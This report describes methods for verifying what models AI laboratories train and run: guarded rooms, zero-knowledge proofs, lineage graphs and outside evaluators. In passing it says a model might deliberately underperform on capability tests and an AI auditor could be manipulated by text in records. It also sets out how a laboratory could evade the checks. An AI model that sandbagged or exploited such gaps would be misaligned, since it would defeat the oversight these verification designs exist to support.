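To re-run one of A's answers, a verifier needs all 810 GB of A's weights and a log that may contain customers' secrets. To re-run part of A's training, it also needs the data, the code and the full state of the training software. A laboratory that handed these over would give a rival everything it needs to copy A. The checks can instead take place somewhere that neither side can abuse, or the laboratory can do the work itself and supply a zero-knowledge proof that it did so correctly.

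### A room that both sides guard

The first approach goes back to at least 2023. Baker and colleagues describe a version that uses a "trusted cluster" of computers away from the laboratory. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can trust their results. The prover controls the room around them. It blocks radio signals, perhaps with a large metal cage, watches what appears on the operators' screens, checks people for storage devices as they leave, and limits how much information goes out. Someone could still bribe a guard, but a laboratory already runs that risk in its own data centres.

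The drawback of a neutral site is that A's weights have to travel there. Cankaya would put the room inside the prover's facility, so that nothing confidential leaves the building even in encrypted form. The room would hold at least three small clusters with different hardware and software. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last, and together they might fill only three racks. A check would run like this:

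1. The verifier's request enters through a one-way optical link, with a laser at one end and a receiver that has no light source at the other.
2. Passive glass splitters give all the clusters identical inputs, and each cluster does the check separately.
3. The clusters compare their results. If they disagree, nothing leaves.
4. The prover's equipment converts the agreed result from light to electricity and back, which removes any signal hidden in the light, and sends it on at a time that reveals nothing.
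5. A splitter returns a copy to the device that produced the result, so the verifier can tell whether the prover altered it.

If no records are suspicious, the message contains only the hashes that the verifier asked about. Otherwise it lists the hashes of the suspicious records. A precedent from nuclear inspection is CIVET, a system that used simple, inspectable hardware to analyse detector readings from warheads and showed inspectors only "go" or "no-go".

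The clusters need fast AI chips, but perhaps nobody in the room will trust them. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer give the fast chip the inputs but not the answer that the laboratory claims. A sabotaged chip then can't fake a match, because it has no access to that answer.

Even a yes-or-no result can leak information. A hostile verifier who wrote the checking program could make it return "fail" whenever a chosen bit of the laboratory's data was 1. At 3,000 verdicts a day, copying A's weights this way would take about six million years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take only two hours. The prover would notice the unexplained failures, but only after the data had leaked. Comparing the clusters' results would not help, since all three would be running the same program. The prover therefore has to examine every program beforehand, and the trusted hardware should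 run only code that both sides have signed.

Keeping the model and its data secret is harder when the check requires judgement, such as deciding whether a long session counts as forbidden research. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could do this work because their memory, unlike a human inspector's, can be wiped afterwards. But an auditor that invents its own questions is hard to approve in advance, and text in the records might manipulate it.

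Cankaya's room has not been built. Open questions include how to supply it with power securely and how many rooms to build. Putting a room in every facility would create more places where secrets could leak, while sharing a few rooms would bring back the problem of moving the secrets.

### Proving a computation without showing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights never reach the verifier's computers. For one of A's answers, the laboratory would prove that running the registered weights on the logged prompt gives the logged answer.

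A proof of training similarly shows, for each step, that the laboratory has weights matching one published hash and a batch from the committed dataset, and that one training step on that batch turns those weights into new ones matching the next hash. This takes more work than proving an answer, because the proof must also cover computing the gradients and updating the weights. A chain of such proofs from the first step to the last would establish the whole training claim.

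To build a proof, software turns the computation into equations over a finite field, for example whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. (If they wrapped around at 7, 5 + 4 would be 2.) For functions that don't fit simple equations, the software uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs. The laboratory commits to all the intermediate values and then answers random challenges. If any equation were false, it would have only a negligible chance of passing.

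*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why making a proof is so slow, even though checking one takes seconds at most. AI chips are designed to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of training an adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model, the proving software allocates about 2.9 TB of memory in total and fits on an 80 GB chip only by handling one layer at a time.

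A proof may also reveal more than the laboratory wants. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the public part of the proof essentially encodes it. Most proofs of a model's answers hide the weights but not the architecture. Cankaya cites one method that hides the architecture too, but it works on image-recognition networks, not language models.

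### Why rounding gets in the way

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which can be checked quickly in exact arithmetic. To test whether C = AB, a verifier picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than recalculating AB.

Rounding breaks the test. Take a computer that keeps three digits, with

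A = (1000, 4), B = [1 0; 1 1], r = (1, 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows of B. The exact product AB is (1004, 4), which the computer rounds to C = (1000, 4). Now Br = (1, 2), so A(Br) = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. But Cr = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The computer did nothing wrong, and the test still fails.

Most existing systems avoid the problem by converting the model to whole numbers first. This hardly affects the quality of the answers. In figures that Cankaya quotes, the conversion raised Llama 2 13B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.520 to 6.528. But the proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. For a logged answer, the verifier could probably treat the difference like ordinary rounding and score it with a method such as DiFR. The problem is more serious for training, because small differences build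 up over thousands of steps and the proved weights would not match the registered file.

### What have proofs cost so far?

*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Since then, researchers have moved from small networks to language models with billions of parameters. The table gives reported performance figures, mostly collected by Xia and colleagues. The measurements were made on different hardware and at different security levels, so only their rough scale is comparable.

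| System | Year | What it proves | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 2024 | One pass of a model with 81 million parameters | About an hour | 128 processor cores |
| zkLLM | 2024 | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | One A100 |
| VeriLoRA | 2026 | One step of training an adapter for a 13-billion-parameter model | About 250 seconds | One A100 |
| Attestable | By November 2026 | Text written by a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model | 0.019 seconds per token | One H100 |

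At 803 seconds a proof, nobody could prove every answer, but proving a random sample is feasible. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips serving a model the size of the one tested in zkLLM. Setting aside 100 of those chips would allow about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers were false.

Model A is 31 times larger. In zkLLM's tests, proving time grew roughly with the square root of model size. If that continued, 3,000 proofs a day for A would occupy about 160 A100s, or about 870 if the time grew in proportion to size. At the speed the company Attestable reports, the proofs would need only about 18 H100s even with proportional growth. Proving a sample of a frontier model's answers therefore looks affordable, although nobody seems to have done it for a model as large as A.

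Attestable's system works with 8-bit whole numbers. If a laboratory ran its models in the same format, the proof could describe the actual calculation and the rounding problem would largely disappear. An agreement might reasonably encourage laboratories to use that format.

Proofs of training are further behind. VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a training step as the step itself takes, and the step changes only a small adapter. But proving a complete fine-tune may be feasible, which would be useful because adapters are hard to detect by other means. At 250 seconds per step, one chip could prove 10,000 steps in 29 days, and 100 chips could do it in about seven hours if they could work on different steps at once. The laboratory would have to train the adapter in the proof's whole-number arithmetic, though, or the verifier would have to accept a small mismatch between the proof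 and the actual training.

### A design for frontier training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would add an overhead of about 500,000 times to training. If A took 60 days to train, proving the run on the same cluster would take about 82,000 years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this figure describes existing methods and not a basic limit. They estimate that their own design, published in June 2026, would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. It works as follows:

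1. Before training, the laboratory publishes h = H(H(specification) | R(data) | R(W₀)). The specification describes one complete training step, R stands for a Merkle root and W₀ for the starting weights. The verifier commits to a secret random seed.
2. The verifier picks random items from the committed data. The laboratory trains for one step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
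3. During the run, the laboratory hashes six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and links the hashes into a chain. Network taps, or network cards that sign what they record, separately hash the traffic between servers.
4. Once the verifier has signed the end of the chain, it reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
5. The laboratory reloads the weights for a chosen step, re-runs it on its own chips and proves that the selected numbers are correct and match the earlier hashes.

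The traffic records give the verifier evidence produced independently of the laboratory. Without them, the laboratory could publish a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place.

The design proves the exact calculation the chips performed, including rounding. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, all whole numbers, and adds equations that enforce the rounding rule. Each multiplication-and-addition step needs about 90 equations, so proving every step would be impractical, and the fast matrix test does not work here. The proof instead checks 4,605 random entries in most of the matrices. If 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry in 100,000 is wrong, the check finds it less than 5% of the time. For changes below 1%, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have no formal guarantee and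 rely on the other layers of defence.

Their cost estimates assume a model of A's size and a training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips' results exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps (81 TB) | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
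| Proofs for 10,610 checks | 0.33% | Estimate based on an assumed proving speed |

Sampling accounts for much of the saving. Of the 10,610 checks, 10,000 each cover a single operation and only 10 each cover a complete step. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost around $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, even though each proof checks only a sample of the numbers. Because of this sampling, a few false steps in a long run could go undetected, as they can when a verifier re-runs random segments.

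Large violations are much easier to catch. If the laboratory trained on twice as much data as it committed to, half of the steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those steps. The proofs can also include a running total of the computation used, which would be useful for an agreement that caps computation. The specification stays secret, although an outsider could work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

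### What the design leaves out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029. They think special verification chips would take six to ten years. Their timetable depends on progress with 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a training step, which computes the gradients. Nobody has yet done this for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters, and they accept that failure at that scale would mean redesigning the protocol.

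The design covers the first stage of training for models that use all their weights on every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, or training spread over several data centres, which together make up much of what frontier laboratories now do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see each as an extension of the design, and suggest starting reinforcement learning with tasks such as mathematics, where a fixed rule can score the answers. The taps also miss traffic between chips in the same server.

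Hardware faults are another difficulty. A run of A's size might suffer 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning, and each would look the same as a small deliberate change. The first proof also does not show where the starting weights came from. Choi and colleagues' data-derived seed would probably solve this problem.

### Proving a score instead of a history

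*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tests the finished model instead of checking the training run. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss on a text. The laboratory then commits to its finished weights before the auditor picks the test texts, so it cannot tune the model to them. Finally, the laboratory runs the model on the texts and proves the score.

The computation required does not depend on how long the laboratory trained the model. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, generating the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second, though these times include only the benchmarked operations. The model's architecture is public.

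The method certifies how a checkpoint performs on the chosen inputs, not how the laboratory made it, even though the name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training. Two versions of A trained on quite different data might get the same score. The method is better suited to checking that a registered model stays within a limit on its abilities. It could also test whether the model has memorised a particular document, but only if the auditor is allowed to see that document.

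Liang and colleagues' proof covers a whole-number copy of the weights, so a verifier would also need evidence linking that copy to the registered file. More generally, a valid proof about committed weights does not necessarily show that they are the substantial model the laboratory claims.

### Room or proof?

For an agreement in the next few years, the guarded room looks like the better choice. It can handle mixture-of-experts models and run new tests without first turning them into equations. Its main weakness is political, because the laboratory must let a rival's computers work on its weights. Proofs remove that problem, and they may soon require little enough computation to replace the room for checking sampled answers. The room would then be used for training records and questions of judgement.

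Both methods start from records that the laboratory committed earlier, so an agreement could begin with the room and switch to proofs later. Choosing hash functions with that switch in mind would help. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one step of SHA-256 takes about 7,500 equations inside a proof, while Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs, takes about 75. Poseidon is too slow for network taps, but a laboratory could register its weights under both.

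## What records are needed when AI systems run the training?

The methods for checking a training run, by repeating parts of it or by proving that it was done as claimed, treat a model's history as one long run on data that the laboratory collected beforehand. AI agents may work differently. An agent can start hundreds of small runs overnight, stop the poor ones, change a setting and resume, merge the two best results and write training data for the next round. A model's history can branch even in ordinary development. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning two variants of the language model Mellum 2 and giving each its own reinforcement-learning run, which produced two deployable checkpoints.

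### Where a fixed-data proof breaks down

To use the proof of training data that Choi and colleagues designed, a laboratory fixes the data, its order and the starting weights before training, then hands over an unbroken series of checkpoints. Each habit of automated research breaks one of the assumptions behind this:

- Many small experiments. The proof assumes that one run is the whole story. If an agent tried 500 runs and kept the best, the transcript of the winner can be true in every detail and still omit the 499 that showed which settings to use.
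- Frequent checkpoints and restarts. The proof assumes that the checkpoints form a single line under the declared settings. An agent that goes back three checkpoints and resumes with a lower learning rate creates a fork and changes the settings midway.
- Merges. The proof assumes that each checkpoint came from the previous one by training. A merged checkpoint has several parents and no training data of its own, so an honest merge looks much like the averaged checkpoints that Choi and colleagues used to simulate a forgery.
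- Data written by other models. The proof assumes that the verifier can judge the data by reading it. A hash fixes the text but does not show who wrote it, so a transcript can pass even if an undeclared model wrote everything in it.
- Reinforcement learning. The proof needs all the data before the run, but here, as Choi and colleagues concede, the model writes it along the way.

### The lineage graph

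A lineage graph covers a whole family of checkpoints instead of a single run. Each node is the hash of a checkpoint. Each edge is the record of a step that produced a new checkpoint v:

(P, D, K, s, C, L) → v

- P lists the hashes of the parents: none for a random start, one for further training, several for a merge.
- D is the Merkle root of the data.
- K is the hash of the code and settings.
- s is the set of random seeds.
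- C is the amount of computation used.
- L identifies who or what launched the run, either an employee or a registered AI system.

The laboratory signs each edge and sends the edge's hash to the verifier when the run ends. A parent must enter the graph before its child, so the graph cannot contain a loop.

Software for parts of this already exists. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a Merkle graph of datasets, preparation scripts, settings and weights. The graph's root is recorded on a shared ledger. *Attestream* (2026) links each model version to its parent, so anyone can trace the model's full ancestry. An agreement about automated research would also need C and L.

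L makes a waiting period enforceable. If a new model is barred from helping to build its successor for 60 days, the verifier can search for edges that the model launched before day 60. When a model launches a run, the command is one of its outputs, so it should appear in the committed logs, where the verifier can re-compute it. A laboratory that credited an agent's run to an employee would have to explain why the same command appears in an AI system's log.

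The verifier can also use the logs to check AI-written data. Each item in D can include the name of the model that wrote it and a reference to the log record of that answer. The verifier could then re-compute a few of these answers to catch text that is credited to A but was written by a stronger, undeclared model. The record also has to include the name of any program that edited the text afterwards.

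Registering every small experiment separately would be tedious. A laboratory could instead file a batch of them as one entry with a Merkle root, and give a checkpoint its own node only when somebody uses it, trains from it or merges it. The batch must also include failed runs, because they used chips too.

### A five-node example

Suppose the laboratory has 10,000 chips. Model A, which took 23 million chip-hours to train last year, is checkpoint 1. This month the laboratory adds four more checkpoints.

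| Checkpoint | Parents | Data | Launched by | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (model A) | None | Web text, books and code | Staff | 23 million |
| 2 | 1 | More code | Staff | 400,000 |
| 3 | 2 | Reinforcement learning on programming tasks | Agent running A | 1,200,000 |
| 4 | 1 | Mathematics, partly written by 2 | Agent running A | 300,000 |
| 5 | 3, 4 and e41… | None (a merge) | Agent running A | Under 100 |

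No checkpoint in the graph has a hash beginning with e41, so checkpoint 5 has a parent that the laboratory never declared. The undeclared parent is easy to detect in this case because the merging software listed every file it opened and nobody edited the list.

A more careful laboratory would delete e41 from the record. The graph would then look complete, but two other checks would fail. Merging is simple arithmetic, so trusted equipment can combine checkpoints 3 and 4 in the declared proportions and hash the result. That hash will not match the hash of checkpoint 5.

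The chip-hours will not add up either. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating a data centre's total computation with sensors such as power meters and checking that the declared jobs account for it. Say the estimate for the month is 7.0 million chip-hours. Declared training took 1.9 million, and answering requests and other declared work took 4.4 million:

7.0 − 1.9 − 4.4 = 0.7 million chip-hours

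If the estimate is accurate to within 3%, measurement error explains at most 0.21 million of the gap. The laboratory now has to account for the rest, which is more than checkpoint 2 needed. The verifier does not know what the chips were doing, and the cause could be a batch of unlogged failed experiments.

### Checks that software can run

A verifier could automate most of the routine checking:

1. Every parent has a node in the graph, and so does every model credited with writing data.
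2. Each parent and each launching system entered the registry before the run began, and the launching system had permission to start training.
3. The hashes and signatures are valid, and merges and changes of numerical format reproduce exactly.
4. The computation declared for each run fits the data declared for it.
5. The computation declared for all jobs adds up to the measured total.
6. Every model that appears in the output logs has a node.

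The fourth check stops a laboratory from hiding a secret run by exaggerating the cost of a declared one. For many large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the chips are H100s running at half their peak speed, the 400,000 chip-hours for checkpoint 2 come to about 7.1 × 10²³ operations, enough to train A on 290 billion tokens. If D contains only 100 billion tokens, training on it leaves about two thirds of the computation unexplained.

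A graph can pass all six checks and still be false. *Attestream* validates every reference when a user registers it, so its graph is always well formed, but a careful forger's graph would be too. The false entries would still have to pass several further tests.

Comparing weights with a method like Thakur and Khoury's would expose many records that name an invented parent, but not records that swap parent and child. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method for predicting which of two related checkpoints is the parent.

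The verifier can also re-run edges at random, which is easier when experiments are small because each takes little compute to repeat. Suppose agents ran 20,000 experiments in a month, averaging 50 chip-hours each, and 20 of the records are false. Re-running 3,000 experiments would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record and would use 150,000 chip-hours, about 2% of the facility's monthly capacity.

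The agents' logs may be the hardest records to reconcile with a false history. Agents write plans, read test results and comment on what went wrong, and the laboratory commits this text as they produce it. An invented history would have to agree with thousands of pages that the laboratory fixed before it knew what it would need to hide. A laboratory that planned the deception from the start could keep the secret project's agents out of the logs, but it would still have to hide their traffic from any network taps.

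A separate branch could still go undetected if it never contributes weights or data to a declared checkpoint and uses less computation than the measurement error. In the example, that error is 210,000 chip-hours a month, or about 290 chips running continuously.

### What would a reinforcement-learning record contain?

In reinforcement learning, the current version of the model (the policy) makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each task, and reward code scores them. After each training step, the updated model generates the next batch of rollouts. *RLVE* (2025) trained small models on tasks that adapt to the model's ability, using 16 rollouts per prompt, each up to 24,576 tokens long.

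The laboratory can commit in advance to whatever will generate the rollouts: the starting checkpoint, the task generator, the reward code and the settings. During the run it would add an entry for each round t to a chain:

cₜ₊₁ = H(cₜ | H(Wₜ) | Rₜ | Qₜ | bₜ)

where Wₜ stands for the weights that wrote the rollouts, Rₜ for the Merkle root of the rollouts and any replies from tools, Qₜ for the root of the rewards, and bₜ for the batch schedule, meaning which rollouts the chips processed together at each moment. If some rollouts came from an older version of the policy, as happens when writing and training overlap, the entry needs that version's hash too. The seed for the next round could depend on cₜ₊₁ and a fresh number from the verifier, so that the laboratory couldn't try many seeds and keep the most convenient rollouts.

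The rollout text takes little space. At four bytes per token, the 16 rollouts for one prompt need at most 1.6 MB. A run with 100 prompts a round and 1,000 rounds would produce at most 157 GB, much less than one copy of A's weights. Keeping the weights from every round would mean storing a thousand copies, so the laboratory would probably save occasional checkpoints and rebuild the weights from other rounds by replaying the training between checkpoints.

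Real projects already keep some of these records. The release checklist in *FSPO* (2026) includes the source code version, a digest of the configuration, a replay check and a log of the actions taken. *LocusRL* (2026) was missing some of these records for one early batch of runs. The researchers had a configuration file that set a maximum of 10 training steps, but they point out that this shows how much training somebody requested, not how much took place. To establish how much took place, they would have needed the original record of the steps completed, the examples used, their order and the resulting checkpoints. They marked the details they could not recover as unavailable.

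### Can a reinforcement-learning run be replayed?

A full replay has to reproduce the rollouts, the rewards and the training steps. Experiments on rollouts are encouraging. *ScaleRLT* (2026) tested looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly. When the replay used the original batch schedule and the same low-level software routines, the token probabilities matched to the last bit in all 167 set-ups, including 36 in which the batch shrank during the run as some answers finished early. With different routines, the probabilities never matched exactly, even though both versions chose the same tokens. They also never matched exactly when an answer that had originally shared a batch was replayed alone. A verifier therefore needs a record of the batch schedule as well as the text.

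Rewards are easy to replay when a program calculates them, as one did for every task in Mellum 2's reinforcement learning. If another model does the scoring, that model needs its own node in the graph. Human ratings and responses from live websites can't be reproduced, so the verifier has to accept the recorded versions or find other evidence for them.

The training steps are harder because laboratories usually generate rollouts with one program and train with another. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that the two programs can calculate quite different probabilities from the same weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that this mismatch can destabilise training on its own. Laboratories therefore have their own reason to remove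 it, which would also help verifiers. The 2025 paper offers routines that make the two programs produce bit-for-bit identical results.

At least one open system can reproduce complete training runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut the overhead of Thinking Machines' method for repeatable answers to about 34%. Working with slime, a training project, they then made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. A frontier run in which agents browse the web for hours would be much harder to reproduce.

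Keeping rollouts, which laboratories typically discard after each round of updates, also creates a new secret to protect. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as another representation of the knowledge the model gained in training. A rival who copied an archive of rollouts might therefore gain much of what the run achieved without seeing the weights. The archive needs the same protection as the weights, and any replay should take place in the guarded room.

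### Proving a single edge

For some edges, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the replay. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a protocol for fine-tuning with adapters:

1. The laboratory publishes the hash of the starting weights, a Merkle root of the data and the hash of a manifest that lists the data sources, settings and rules.
2. A sampling program picks each batch, either from a public seed that anyone can check or in secret, with a proof that every example belongs to the committed data.
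3. The laboratory proves each training step, and hashes link the proofs into a chain.
4. Software folds all the proofs into a single one.

Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step, depending on the adapter's size. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take one prover two to four days. The final proof is 4 to 6 MB, and checking it takes less than 0.2 seconds. The approximations needed for the proof raise the model's perplexity by 2 to 3%.

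The protocol can also enforce quotas. Each example carries tags for its source and licence, and the proof shows that no category exceeded its limit. An agreement could use this to cap AI-written data. But the proof doesn't check that the tags are accurate, so a laboratory could evade the cap by labelling a model's answers as human writing.

Some caution about the paper seems wise. It defines the hash at each step both as a hash of the weights and as a hash of the running history, and these would not match. A registry needs the hash of the weights. The paper also has long passages on Wi-Fi sensing that have little to do with fine-tuning, and another team needs to confirm its performance figures.

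Even if the figures are correct, the method covers only part of a lineage graph. It handles adapters better than full training runs, and secret sampling prevents anyone else from doing a replay. The data must exist before training starts, so the method could cover training on stored pairs of better and worse answers, an extension that Akgül and colleagues outline, but not reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts.

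### What signatures add

A lineage graph could reuse much of the tooling that software companies built to track where their components come from. Model signing adds a signature to the manifest of a model's files to show who vouched for them. An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its datasets, base model and software libraries.

Signed build records describe how a product was made. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) outlines the main tools: in-toto links signed records of each step, SLSA grades how trustworthy a build record is, and W3C PROV provides a standard vocabulary for recording what came from what.

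All of these authenticate a statement without showing that it is true. If the laboratory signs a record stating that it trained checkpoint 4 only on textbooks, the signature is valid whatever data it used. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* about programs that certify data from the web, which can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular site but not that the report is correct.

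A signature is still useful because the laboratory can't later deny or quietly revise what it signed. If a replay contradicts the signed record, the verifier can show the contradiction to others.

Honest records are often wrong too. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* cites research on software builds, where programmers declare which files each step depends on. One project found faulty declarations in 31 open-source programs. A tool called Rattle avoids the problem by tracing the files a build actually uses. Training software should also trace the files it uses, as the merging program did when it recorded e41.

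### When does an updated model need its own declaration?

The law has to specify when an updated model counts as a new one. Treating every training step as a new model would require more approvals than anyone could handle, but ignoring updates altogether would let a laboratory make model A far more capable under its old registration. The European Union has had to decide this for its AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, are not binding, but they set out the interpretation the Commission has used since enforcement began in August 2026.

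The guidelines treat a company's own updates and other companies' changes very differently. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the same company develops from that run counts as the same model. If a different company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of a new one when the change is significant. The indicative test is whether

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used for the original

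Under these rules, all five checkpoints in the example are one model, because one laboratory made them all. This makes some sense for the AI Act, under which the provider of a high-risk general-purpose model must assess its risks throughout its life. It would not work for a registry meant to spot successors. The Act also focuses on models that reach the market. Internal use counts if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights, so the Act may not cover a model that only does research.

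An agreement could apply the one-third test to the laboratory itself, but it would have to deal with small updates. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not specify whether a series of modifications that together reach one third would count. The answer makes an enormous difference:

- If A gets an update every week that uses 1% of its original computation, no single update comes close to the threshold. The running total passes one third in week 34.
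- If each update uses 30% of everything spent on the model so far, and the comparison starts afresh each time, no update ever crosses the threshold. After ten updates the laboratory has spent 1.3¹⁰, or nearly 14 times, the original computation.

Real reinforcement-learning runs can use much less than one third of the computation used to train the original model. The longest run in *RLVE* took about 1,500 H100-hours, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations if the chips ran at half their peak speed. The Commission's guidelines estimate that one model with 1.5 billion parameters took 1.66 × 10²³ operations to train. A run of 1,500 H100-hours on that model would use 1.6% of the original computation, so it would take 21 such runs to pass one third.

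The verifier can easily calculate the running total from a lineage graph by adding up C for every edge between the last approved checkpoint and the new one, counting each edge once. For checkpoint 5, the total is 1.9 million chip-hours, or 8% of what A took. That is well below one third, even though the laboratory has added a large reinforcement-learning run and merged two branches.

For the most powerful models, the guidelines' total includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. If a model generates 100 answers and the company trains on the best 10, all 100 count. When models are merged, the training of all the combined weights counts. But the total leaves out the training of the parent model in distillation, and exploratory experiments that added only to the researchers' knowledge. A successor distilled from a powerful secret model could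 therefore appear to have taken little computation. Companies' estimates may also be off by 30%, so a declared figure of 30% could really be 39%.

The amount of computation used in an update is only a proxy for what the update changes. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider measuring the change directly, by comparing the model's abilities or its answers to individual questions before and after the update. For automated research, the most relevant comparison would be how well each version does AI research. Such tests are noisy, though, and a model might perform below its ability.

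A workable rule would probably combine the two measures. The laboratory would log every update, and would need new approval once the updates together had used more than a few per cent of the original computation, or once research ability had risen by an agreed amount. A merge with weights from outside the approved family would need approval however little computation it took. The laboratory would also need approval to let a model launch training runs, since this could matter a great deal without changing any weights.

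## Who can check a laboratory's internal models today?

As of December 2026, no outsider routinely receives a laboratory's hashes, logs or training records. The evaluators who have come closest work at a company's invitation. The EU and California have laws that cover some internal models, but their regulators rely heavily on documents the company writes.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR also received internal training metrics and learned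 when models had become available to most of the staff. An inspector enforcing a waiting period would want those dates, because a model's public launch date doesn't show how long the company has been using it internally.

Most of the team judged that by October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included.

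Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

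The access still revealed information that the public could not have seen. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

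None of this confirmed which models were in use. METR relied on the company's records and on conversations with staff. It did not ask to run the unreleased models and had no access to them. It had benchmark scores and a date that Anthropic attributed to a model, but neither identifies a set of weights. An interview might expose a mislabelled model if the employee knew about it and chose to say so. Data on training compute could reveal a gap between what the chips did and what the company declared, but the company supplied the figures, so they are weak evidence for the completeness claim.

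METR had slightly more to work with when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview (METR, 2026). It also had API access to the model, with visible reasoning, for 10 business days. An evaluator with that access could save the model's answers to a set of fingerprinting questions and ask the public version the same questions after launch. This would be a modest test of the output claim, but it would not show what Anthropic's own researchers were using.

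### Evaluators with employee-like access

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, embedded evaluators would monitor how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power.

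With this kind of access, an evaluator could test the file claim using existing tools. Hashing model A's 810 GB of weights takes under three minutes on fast storage, so an evaluator allowed onto the servers could hash them at random times and compare the results with a list the company had committed to earlier. The obstacle is that the company controls access. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the 11-week assessment, and a company that chooses which servers an evaluator sees can hide one.

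Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This objection is strong against audits of whether a model is safe, but weaker against identity checks, because a company can state precisely which file it is running and an inspector can disprove a false statement. However, even a perfect identity check would not show whether the model should have been approved.

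### What can the European Commission inspect?

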